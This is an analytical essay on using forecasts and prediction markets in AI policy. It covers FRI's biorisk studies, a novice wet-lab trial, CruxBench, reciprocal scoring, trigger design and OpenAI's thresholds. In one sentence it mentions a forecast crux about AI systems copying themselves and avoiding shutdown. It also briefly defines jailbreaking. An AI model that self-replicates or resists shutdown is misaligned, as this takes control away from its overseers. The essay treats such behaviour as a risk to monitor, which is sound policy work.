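The argument that conditional markets can mislead governments goes back at least to a 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. The dispute intensified in 2025, when the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that using these markets to make decisions doesn't work. One example is a market on whether there will be a nuclear war if the US president orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider the danger of American and Russian forces fighting each other. They would also reason that a president who gave such an order was probably willing to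 take other risks, so the price would reflect those risks as well as the danger from the no-fly zone itself.

Hanson's answer is to base the decision on market prices alone, so that it can't depend on anything the prices leave out. Dynomight replies with an example involving two coins. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 if the coin is flipped and lands heads, and only the coin with the more expensive contract is flipped. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41 percent chance of being one that always lands tails. A trader should pay more for B, even though it is slightly less likely to land heads, because if other traders discover that it always lands tails, they will sell, B won't be flipped, and she will get her money back.

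This shows that a contract's price isn't the average effect of choosing that option. The discrepancy does less damage to the decision itself. If traders discover which kind of coin B is, following the market means flipping B if it always lands heads and A otherwise. That gives heads about 84 percent of the time, much better than always flipping A. If everyone bids up B expecting somebody else to find out and nobody does, following the market does one percentage point worse than always flipping A.

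Dynomight also proves that no scheme of payments can correct the prices if the market always cancels bets below some threshold. Two traders may agree about what would happen if bets go ahead but disagree about what would happen if they don't. Both expect the same payments under any scheme, so they bid the same even though their overall estimates differ. The proof doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' solution, because their rule gives every option some chance of going ahead.

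A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, argues that the bias can arise even without secret information or trick coins. Suppose a market decides whether to approve a bailout when an economic crisis may be near. If traders believe the market would approve a bailout only when the economy looked bad, the contracts that assume approval will trade at low prices, and the market may reject a bailout that would have helped. A market could wrongly reject an emergency AI law for the same reason.

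The essay also gives a reason to doubt random settlement, in which the market pays out only in the rare cases when a coin flip determines the decision. In its example, a bad contractor called Pork, Inc. bids against a better rival. Officials use the coin flip 1 percent of the time and otherwise usually pick the company with the higher market price. Pork would lose its bets only about 0.5 percent of the time but win the contract about 79 percent of the time, so it could afford to risk nearly 160 times the contract's value on manipulating the price. An organizer could make manipulation harder by running many markets at once and letting honest traders use the same money in all of them, since only a few would pay out. Nobody has shown that this would be enough against a rich company.

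Real evidence is scarce. The essay cites markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them. Low-priced features did worse than their prices implied, perhaps because traders assumed Ford wouldn't test a feature without a good reason. But Ford may have refunded some of those bets instead of settling them at zero, which could also explain why the prices were too high. The essay calls the evidence circumstantial.

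Both sides accept that a conditional price can reflect information about why someone made a decision, but Hanson regards the resulting bias as rare or fixable. The conditions he relies on are unlikely to hold for AI safety rules. Governments tend to adopt these rules in response to danger, companies and intelligence agencies hold information that traders lack, and no legislature is about to let market prices determine its decisions. Dynomight recommends running more conditional markets but treating the results as skeptically as statistics from a non-randomized study, which seems right for this field.

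### The 2025 biorisk study

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, its most direct attempt to inform AI policy. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.) The paper reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 percent had doctorates. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

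Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised this estimate for 13 scenarios about what AI could do and for several safeguards.

| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI has enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
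| The same, with two kinds of safeguard in place | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers about AI's capabilities. Some of the other capabilities raised the experts' estimates by about as much as the virology test did.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the virology condition concerned the result of an evaluation performed in the first quarter of 2026. A forecaster could take a strong result as evidence that AI was advancing faster than she had thought, and that by 2028 it would probably be able to do much else that could help an attacker. The increase from 0.3 to 1.5 percent includes the risk from those other abilities, so a developer who made its model worse at this one test would not necessarily remove 1.2 percentage points of risk.

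The influenza condition is closer to a causal one. The researchers asked experts to assume that AI "had enabled" 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and then say how their forecasts would change with safeguards in place. Because the question specifies what AI has enabled before it introduces the safeguards, as in the second remedy above, a forecaster can't take the safeguards as a sign that AI has become more capable. But she could still infer other things from them. A government that had passed such laws might also be better at detecting outbreaks, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are. Or it might have passed them after a narrow escape, which would make them look less effective. A lottery wording would have reduced both problems.

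With that caution, the drop from 1.25 to 0.4 percent is the most useful result for a policymaker. The safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the assumed capability had added. An agency could compare this reduction of 0.85 percentage points with the cost of the safeguards, but only after multiplying the reduction by the probability that the capability arrives. If that probability is 10 percent, the scenario contributes 0.085 percentage points to the expected benefit.

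The agency would also have to know exactly which safeguards the forecast covered. The institute's main findings list measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse) and a legal requirement that companies making DNA and RNA to order screen their customers and orders. Later, the institute adds a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary, with the files needed to run them kept private. This makes the policy much more drastic, and someone who read only the main findings could attribute the whole reduction to the milder version.

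Screening would require new legislation. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, recommends that the United States adopt universal screening of orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) and mandatory reporting of customers who fail the checks.

### A condition that had already come true

The test in the first scenario was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed with 57 virologists. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes 322 multiple-choice questions, many with images, about practical laboratory problems. The writers designed the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. Each expert answered questions in their own specialty that they had not helped write or review. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that the experts scored 22.1 percent on average,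 while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts.

The forecasting question asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists, a higher bar than beating individuals. The median respondent expected this after 2030. After collecting the forecasts, the institute and SecureBio measured the teams and found that o3 had already reached the threshold by April 2025. They thought AI had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

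The respondents' timing was therefore wrong by at least five years, though they may have overestimated virologists as well as underestimated AI. Nobody had yet measured what a top team of virologists would score, so respondents had to guess that score as well as how quickly AI would improve.

The risk now may be lower than 1.5 percent. By the coherence rule, a forecaster who gave both median answers, 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI passed the test, can't have thought a pass by early 2026 more than 20 percent likely. She was picturing an unlikely world in which AI had advanced unusually fast. AI may instead have passed early because the test demanded less than she imagined, in which case the pass should raise her estimate less than she said it would. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used only the questions without images, describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge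 rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

Later forecasts didn't rise to 1.5 percent either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for a laboratory trial that began after o3's result was known. The forecasters' median risk estimate for 2028 was still 0.3 percent.

This suggests that the earlier conditional forecasts were a poor guide to what forecasters would think once the condition came true. It isn't a direct test, because a different group answered a slightly broader question.

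The epidemic record won't soon show whether the true risk is 1.5 percent or 0.3 percent. The chance that 2028 passes without such an epidemic is 98.5 percent at the higher risk and 99.7 percent at the lower.

The study was still useful to policymakers in 2025 because it showed that experts who thought the threshold was years away would have considered reaching it alarming. That was a good reason to look at safeguards without waiting for more evidence. AI Frontiers argues for moving quickly because developers may need months to decide what a model should refuse, train it to do so and add filters to every product.

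She couldn't subtract 0.4 from 1.5 percent and call the difference the benefit of the safeguards. The study's summary reports the two figures close together, but the experts gave the 0.4 percent for a world in which half of non-experts can make influenza, and o3's test score doesn't show that we live in that world. To estimate what the safeguards would achieve now, researchers would have to start from the fact that AI has passed the test and ask how likely it is that half of non-experts can make influenza. They would then have to ask about the risk if that is true and if it isn't, each time with a lottery imposing the safeguards and with it not imposing them.

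## Testing whether chosen questions were informative

A VOI score is a prediction about how someone's beliefs will change, and it can be wrong. Once a crux resolves, researchers can check whether forecasts of the ultimate question changed. If they asked for conditional forecasts beforehand, they can also check whether forecasters changed their forecasts as much as they said they would. If the ultimate question also resolves, they can check whether the new forecasts were more accurate than the old ones.

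A crux can pass one of these tests and fail another. The forecaster in the grid example said that an attack would raise her estimate of the probability of an AI disaster from 5 to 15 percent. If the attack happens and she moves only to 7 percent, her belief has changed, but she has learned about a twentieth as much as she expected, measured in bits. If she moves to 15 percent, she has updated as planned, but she may have misjudged what the attack meant, which could make her forecast worse.

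Accuracy matters most and is the hardest to test. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, learning whether the attack happened should improve her expected Brier score on the disaster from 0.0475 to 0.0450. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing an improvement that small from luck, researchers would need about 1,400 unrelated questions of the same kind. They can't get that many for AI disasters, so the best evidence on accuracy comes from more ordinary events.

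### A test on prediction markets

CruxBench tests language models as question writers. Dai and colleagues started with 108,101 markets on Polymarket, a large prediction market, and kept 293 as ultimate questions. They removed sports, cryptocurrency and weather markets, near duplicates, and markets with little trading. For each remaining market, they picked a random window of up to 30 days. Eight models read the same news articles from before the window, and each wrote one yes-or-no crux that should resolve within it.

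Another model then searched the news to find out how and when each crux had resolved. Its answers and dates agreed with human checks 92.6 percent of the time. Dai and colleagues compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before each crux resolved with the average in the 24 hours after. They scored any crux that could not be resolved as zero, so that a model couldn't benefit from vague wording.

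One difficulty is that VOI averages over both possible answers to a crux, but only one of them happens. If police arrest a suspect, nobody can observe what the price would have been without the arrest. Dai and colleagues therefore don't estimate the VOI of any single crux. They calculate the KL divergence between the prices before and after each resolution, and average it over all of a model's cruxes:

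average VOI ≈ (1/n) × Σ KL(price after ‖ price before)

Suppose a model writes 100 cruxes with the same probabilities as the grid attack question. About 20 will resolve yes, with a divergence of 0.101 bits each, and about 80 will resolve no, with a divergence of 0.0115 bits each. The average divergence is 0.0295 bits, which equals the grid attack question's VOI, although no single crux has that score.

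The method assumes that prices match what traders believe and don't drift predictably, so that the average price after a resolution equals the average price before it. Dai and colleagues checked for drift in 2,088 resolutions and found almost none. The method also assumes that the change in price comes from the crux rather than from other news in the same two days, that there are enough unrelated questions to average out chance, and that yes and no answers appear in the data as often as they really occur.

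The last assumption will often fail for questions about AI risk. A question with a 2030 deadline can resolve yes at any time before then, but it usually can't resolve no until 2030. Someone who counted only the resolved questions in 2028 would see mostly yeses. For cruxes like the grid attack, she would get an average of 0.101 bits, more than three times the true figure. CruxBench avoids this problem because every window had closed before the analysis.

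### A small advantage over random timing

| Source of the timing | Average VOI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cruxes by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 bits | 0.009 to 0.023 |
| Cruxes by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 bits | 0.007 to 0.020 |
| Cruxes by GPT-5.4 | 0.013 bits | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Cruxes by the other five models | 0.009 to 0.012 bits | |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 bits | 0.006 to 0.009 |
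| The best moment, in hindsight | 0.129 bits | 0.100 to 0.157 |

Random timing scores above zero because KL divergence is never negative, so any price movement adds to the score, including movement from noise and unrelated news. The best model beat random timing by 0.009 bits, and that margin is a little over half of the model's score. The hindsight figure is an upper bound because it uses the largest price movement in each window, which nobody could have reliably predicted.

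Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing, and Dai and colleagues didn't correct for having tested eight. With a standard correction, the second and third models' results would no longer be significant, and the first model's might not be either. The ranking is also uncertain. KL divergence and the fall in entropy should have the same average in a large enough sample, but when Dai and colleagues used the fall in entropy instead of KL divergence, GPT-5.4 fell from third to sixth and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from last to fourth.

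A single question can change a model's overall score. One market asked whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. The price jumped when the group announced its return in November, and four models had written cruxes that resolved on that announcement. Each model scored 0.50 bits, which added 0.0017 to its average over 293 questions. That increase is more than a tenth of GPT-5.4's overall score and more than half of the gap between GPT-5.4 and the leader.

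Still, the scores correlated strongly with the models' general ability (0.90 across the eight models). This suggests that more capable models write better cruxes, even if the benchmark can't reliably separate models that are close together.

### When the answer arrives too late to move the price

Small differences in wording had large effects on the scores. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a crux on whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect by mid-November, and DeepSeek V3.1 generated one on whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. On October 25, authorities announced two arrests, and the market price rose from about 24 to 43 percent. The Claude crux resolved that day and scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when traders had already taken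 the arrests into account, so the DeepSeek crux scored 0.002 bits.

Dai and colleagues use this example to show that a question writer has to choose the right criteria as well as the right event. They are right, but the scores exaggerate the difference between the two questions. Someone choosing between them on October 21 would have learned almost the same amount from a yes on either. The stricter question scored near zero because CruxBench measures only what traders learned within a day of its resolution, not everything they had learned since it opened. The first question is better for someone who needs the earliest possible warning, but the choice matters little to someone who will read the answers in December.

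The same feature probably makes the benchmark underrate reassuring answers. About 64 percent of the cruxes resolved no because their deadlines passed without the event happening. Traders usually learn such answers gradually. If the question is whether someone will be arrested, for example, each day without an arrest lowers the chance of one before the deadline, and by the last day there is almost nothing left to learn. Much of the good news about AI risk would arrive this way. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the worried group expected to be reassured if years passed without anyone finding that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. A test that looked only at the last two days of 2029 would show no effect from this crux.

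Researchers could instead compare forecasts on the day a question opens with forecasts on the day it resolves. This would capture gradual learning, but also the effects of everything else that happened in between. For questions lasting several years, researchers would need to ask forecasters why they changed their estimates.

### Did the cruxes improve forecasts?

Dai and colleagues also tested how much knowing a crux's answer would improve the accuracy of forecasts. They asked three other language models to forecast each market's outcome as of the start of the window, first without a crux and then with one crux and its eventual answer, which the models could not have known at that date. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the models' average Brier score fell from 0.198 to 0.176, an improvement of about 11 percent. The median market price scored 0.116, so the models were still far less accurate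 than the traders.

Cruxes from all eight models improved the Brier score, including those from models that did no better than random timing. One possible reason is that a relevant question can help a forecaster even without its answer, by drawing her attention to something she had overlooked. Giving the forecasting models the crux without its answer would have separated the effect of the question from the effect of the answer.

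Cruxes that moved prices didn't always improve forecasts much. GPT-5.4 was third on VOI, but its cruxes improved the Brier score only slightly. Dai and colleagues read them and found that many were about public announcements or statements of intent. Traders react to these statements, which may be weak evidence of what people will eventually do. An agency watching AI companies could have the same problem if it asked whether a company would announce a safety policy rather than whether it would delay a product under that policy.

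Cruxes resolved yes 32.4 percent of the time when the ultimate question resolved yes and 29.5 percent of the time when it resolved no. The difference of 3 percentage points is not distinguishable from zero, but it understates how informative the cruxes were, because a yes on a crux does not always make a yes on the ultimate question more likely. A crux about whether negotiations will collapse is informative about a peace agreement because a yes makes the agreement less likely, and cruxes like this would cancel out the others. For the three strongest models, the difference was 11 to 12 points.

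CruxBench provides little direct evidence about AI catastrophes. Its ultimate questions resolved within months. Dai and colleagues dropped windows in which the price stayed within 10 points of 0 or 100 percent, so a risk that remained at 1 percent would not have qualified. They also could use only models whose training ended before the events, which excluded the newest models. The benchmark is useful evidence that models can sometimes identify informative news a few weeks ahead, and that they can easily write a clear, resolvable question that gives traders no new information.

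Researchers can set up the same kind of test for AI risk in advance. McCaslin and colleagues have done part of this on Metaculus by asking for forecasts of extinction conditional on each of four indicators. When an indicator resolves, researchers can compare the new extinction forecast with the earlier one conditional on that result. They should also look for large changes in the extinction forecast when no indicator has resolved. If forecasts jump after an accident that narrowly misses a question's criteria, the question was about the right subject but had the wrong threshold.

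### A laboratory trial as an indicator

A trial of AI assistance in biology let forecasters see how they would respond to evidence about a serious risk. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which normally block some dangerous requests, were off.

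Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

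This result is strong evidence that the tasks were hard for novices, but weak evidence about whether AI helped. Because so few participants succeeded, the 95 percent interval for AI's effect runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of finding a significant difference.

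A forecast question might ask whether the trial will find a significant benefit from AI. The chance that the answer is no is about 95 percent if AI makes no difference and 64 percent if AI doubles the odds of success. After a no, someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely would assign only a 60 percent probability to AI making no difference. If the trial had been large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the doubling, a no would have raised that probability to about 90 percent. A question writer should therefore check how large a planned study is before using its result as an indicator.

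Other results from the trial were more favorable to AI. In the cell task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (p = .059). The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance. But it suggests that a question about how far participants progress would be a better indicator than one about how many finish, because the answer would also reflect partial progress.

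The trial also left out important parts of a real attempt. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and models have improved since 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that AI could enable.

### What forecasters expected, and how they responded

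Before the results were available, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the AI group was five times the actual success rate. Chance in a small trial doesn't explain the gap. If novices with AI had a 27 percent chance of success, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in a million. The people running the trial had also overestimated the success rate, and had planned the trial's size on the assumption that 40.4 percent of the AI group would succeed.

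Superforecasters came closest on both rates, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The virologists were furthest off, but their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' imply that AI would double it. Which group looks better therefore depends on whether the question is about the number of successes or AI's effect on it. That effect is usually more important for AI policy.

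Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Three months later they told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again, and 65 of the 77 replied. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

The forecasters' beliefs changed, but we can't be sure the trial was the reason. They had also seen one another's forecasts, and three months of news had passed. Their estimates became much more similar, which could be because they had seen the same evidence or were reluctant to stand out. Showing some of them the other forecasts but not the trial's results would have helped separate these explanations.

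The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded, the forecasters' median risk estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half of participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3 percent.

These answers allow a rough comparison between how much forecasters said they would update and how much they did. Their answers imply 2.3 times as much risk at a 25 percent success rate as at 5 percent. They had expected 27 percent in the 2025 trial and then learned that it was 5 percent, so we might expect them to have cut their risk estimates by more than half, but the median fell by only a third. People may respond less to a real result than to an imagined one, but the smaller change may also be reasonable, because a trial of older models is weaker evidence about 2028 than a trial of newer ones. Medians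 can't show which explanation is right, because the person with the median forecast on one question may be far from the median on another. A proper test would compare each person's conditional forecast from before the result with their forecast afterward.

The forecasters don't expect a repeat of the trial to produce a fivefold improvement soon. Their median forecast for the AI group is a 7 percent success rate in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Suppose a forecaster puts the outbreak risk at 0.2 percent and would raise that to 0.7 percent if a repeat found the fivefold improvement, which she thinks has a 5 percent chance of happening. Learning whether it did would remove about 1.4 percent of her uncertainty. This is close to the superforecasters' average for the interview questions about AI that resolve by 2030. The trial could be finished within months.

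### The forecast that should have been higher

The gap between these forecasts and the 2025 biorisk study is larger. The study's median expert put the risk at 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists. AI had already done so when the 77 forecasters gave their initial forecast of 0.3 percent.

The difference in definitions can't explain this. The later question counts outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage as well as those that kill 100,000 people, so anyone who answered both should give the later one at least as high a probability. The difference in samples might explain it, since the 1.5 percent came from experts alone, while superforecasters made up more than a third of the later group. The middle half of the 77 forecasts also ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range, so a different selection of people could easily have produced a different median. Some of the 77 forecasters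 may not have known about the virology result or may not have accepted it.

FRI could resolve much of this by telling the original experts that the condition has been met and asking them for a new estimate. If they now say 0.3 percent, their conditional forecasts were a poor guide to their own beliefs. If they say 1.5 percent, the gap comes from the choice of forecasters.

The virology test and the Active Site trial also gave conflicting signals about the same generation of models. The novices in the trial could use o3, the model that matched the best team of virologists, and Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's models partly for their scores on that test. They suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not recognize a wrong answer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn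 by watching. A high score on the test could still mean that AI is dangerous when used by a trained biologist, which the trial did not examine.

Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match the virologists and overestimated how much it would help novices. Parry and colleagues remark that AI's benchmark scores have generally risen faster than most forecasters expected, and Prieto found the same in the Metaculus tournament. Raising every forecast about AI to correct for this would be a mistake, because someone who had done so after the virology result would have made an even worse prediction about the trial. Forecasters need separate records for test scores and for effects on what people can do, and the second record is still very short.

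Even a long record on near-term questions may not show whose extinction forecasts to trust. In the XPT, Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. If more and less worried forecasters expect similar things in the next few years, scoring their forecasts for those years won't show which group has better judgment.

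### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

The substitute score that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed for distant questions is based on reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, reward each forecaster for predicting the median forecast of a separate team. The smaller the squared distance between her answer and that median, the larger her prize.

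A question that nobody alive will see resolved illustrates the incentive: how many people will pandemics kill in the next century? Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after building a serious model. Once they have settled on any of these answers, anyone who changes theirs alone loses the prize, so the answers that took little or no work are as stable as the one from the model.

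Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always does the work. They can match that person's answer only by doing the work too, so the careful answer is the only stable one left. This depends on people who study the question carefully reaching the same conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, the choice people make when they want to coordinate but can't communicate.

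Karger and colleagues tested the method in an experiment on questions that could be resolved. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against the outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, teams of superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams largely agreed, and their estimates provided a ranking of the policies while governments were still choosing among them.

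One objection is that the method rewards consensus rather than truth. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent but expects the other team's median to be 1 percent. She expects to miss that median by 9 percentage points if she reports her own estimate, and to match it if she reports 1 percent. The scoring rule therefore gives her an incentive to hide her disagreement, and if she does, her evidence for the higher figure is lost too.

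Karger and colleagues anticipate this and reply that a forecaster has no reason to expect bias from people with excellent records, so her best guess about their answer is her best guess about the truth. In case she has private information, they recommend large teams whose members share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the same article she did, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent.

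These replies work better for a pandemic policy than for AI risk. Nobody has a record of accuracy on human extinction. Forecasters also know from the published results that superforecasters tend to give low figures and AI safety researchers high ones, so they can predict the other team's median without studying the question. A published number is an easier Schelling point than the result of weeks of research. The calculation about private information also assumes each person has an independent chance of finding it. If the information is an AI company's confidential test result, 50 outsiders may all miss it because none of them can see it.

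The experiment doesn't answer this objection, because a reward for consensus does little harm on questions where the consensus is about right. Karger and colleagues proposed a more relevant test in 2022. Forecasters would answer questions that resolve one, two or more years later, and would also predict the other team's answers. Researchers could then see how quickly the two kinds of forecast diverge as the deadline gets further away. Karger and colleagues predicted, but had not shown, that reciprocal forecasts would lose accuracy more slowly, because forecasters get feedback on them within days.

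Asking people to predict others' forecasts can be useful even if the answers reveal nothing about the risk itself. In the XPT, the people most worried about AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts. Someone who makes that mistake may think a conclusion is widely shared when it isn't. To keep disagreement visible, organizers should collect each person's own forecast separately and never replace it with their prediction of the group's forecast.

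Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal would also use reciprocal scoring to choose questions. One team would draw a conditional tree, and another would predict forecasts for each branch. To compare questions, the researchers would use an evidence ratio:

evidence ratio = |mean forecast after a yes − mean forecast after a no| / average spread of forecasts within each branch

In their example, the chance of very rapid economic growth by 2045 is 45 percent if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and 10 percent if it doesn't. If forecasters' answers have a standard deviation of 15 points in each case, the ratio is 35/15, or 2.3. For a question about the result of a baseball game, the ratio is about zero. Unlike VOI, this ratio ignores how likely a yes is, so it can favor questions that will almost certainly resolve no. It also rises when forecasters agree more closely, whether or not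 they are right.

The proposal includes a test of whether such questions affect policymakers. Researchers would randomly show some policymakers forecasts from trees with high evidence ratios and others forecasts from weaker trees or ordinary platform questions, then compare how much each group changed its views. They could also add a few short-term questions to every set and score the policymakers' own forecasts on them, to check whether those who changed their minds had become more accurate.

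## Turning indicators into planned responses

An official can read a forecast, change her mind and still do nothing, because nobody has decided what should happen next. A trigger is an indicator value that people agree in advance will start a specific response, such as limiting access to an AI model once it passes a certain test.

### What a trigger has to specify

Suppose a regulator is worried about AI models that can break into computer networks. A complete trigger might look like this:

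| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How many of ten simulated company networks a model can take over without human help |
| Value | Three |
| Who checks, and how often | A public testing institute, before each release and every three months afterward |
| Response | The developer limits the model to vetted customers while the institute runs a second test |
| Time the response needs | Two weeks |
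| Who may waive it | The head of the regulator, in a published decision that expires after 30 days |

The last row matters because a developer with a product to sell will ask for an exception. If the rule doesn't say who can grant one, the most senior person available will probably decide under pressure. Because the exception expires after a month, somebody then has to defend it again.

The regulator should also decide what happens if there is no result, since a developer could otherwise avoid the response by delaying the test. The simplest rule is to treat a missed test as a score of three. The trigger should include a condition for ending the response, or a temporary restriction may last for years because nobody wants to be responsible for lifting it.

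### Leaving enough time

An indicator is useful as a trigger only if it reaches its threshold early enough to leave time for the whole response before the harm occurs. That time includes waiting for the next check, confirming the result, making a decision and carrying it out. Suppose a regulator checks every three months, takes one month to confirm a result and two to decide, and developers then need six months to install safeguards. If a model crosses the threshold just after a check, the whole process takes 12 months. With an indicator that gives nine months' warning, the safeguards could arrive three months late, even though they take only six months to install.

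If an indicator grows at a steady rate, we can work out where to set the trigger. Suppose it doubles every d months and the response takes L months:

trigger value = dangerous value / 2^(L/d)

Suppose the harm becomes possible when AI can complete 160-hour projects unaided, the length of project it can complete doubles every four months, and the safeguards take twelve months to prepare. Project length would double three times in those twelve months, so the trigger should be 20 hours. A regulator who thought the doubling time was seven months would set it at 49 hours. AI would then get from 49 to 160 hours in about seven months, and the safeguards would be five months late. The regulator should therefore recalculate the trigger whenever the growth rate changes. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI begins to transform society in the late 2020s, and recommend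 following several indicators in real time.

Setting a trigger early makes an unnecessary response more likely, because an AI that can complete 20-hour projects is weaker evidence of danger than one that can complete 160-hour projects. The alternative is to respond faster. If the regulator drafts the rules and developers build the safeguards beforehand, the response might take four months instead of 12, and the trigger could then be 80 hours.

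### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and a test raises an alarm for 80 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test catches 40 of them. It also raises an alarm for 95 of the 950 safe models. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, are true, even though the test gives the right answer for nearly 90 percent of models.

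As dangerous models become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If only 1 percent of models were dangerous, about 7 percent of the alarms would be true. A result with no alarm is more reliable. In the original example, only 10 of the 865 models that pass (1.2 percent) are dangerous.

A 30 percent chance of danger may still justify a response, depending on the response's cost. Suppose releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000, and a long suspension costs 300 and prevents 90 percent of that loss. Suspension is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above 300/900, or 33 percent, so one alarm that puts the chance at 30 percent isn't quite enough to justify it.

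The regulator could instead restrict access for a few weeks, at a cost of 10, and run a second test with the same error rates. It would suspend the model only after a second alarm. If the two tests make independent errors, the second will raise an alarm for 32 of the 40 dangerous models and about 9.5 of the 95 safe ones. After two alarms, a model has a 77 percent chance of being dangerous.

| Policy | Cost of responses, per 1,000 models | Remaining harm | Total |
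|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Suspend after one alarm | 40,500 | 14,000 | 54,500 |
| Restrict after one alarm, suspend after two | 13,800 | 21,200 | 35,000 |

Suspending after one alarm is worse than never responding, because the regulator suspends so many safe models. If it waits for a second alarm, it misses eight additional dangerous models but avoids suspending about 85 safe ones.

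If suspension cost less than about 91, suspending after one alarm would be better than waiting for a second. The two-step policy assumes that the restriction prevents harm while the second test runs. If a dangerous model could do irreversible damage in those weeks, the regulator would need a stronger first response. If the second test makes the same errors as the first, it adds to the cost without providing new information.

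### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

AI companies' safety policies contain some of the most important triggers now in use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

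OpenAI had promised that if a model became Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The trigger therefore had an indicator and a threshold, but an important part of the response was undefined.

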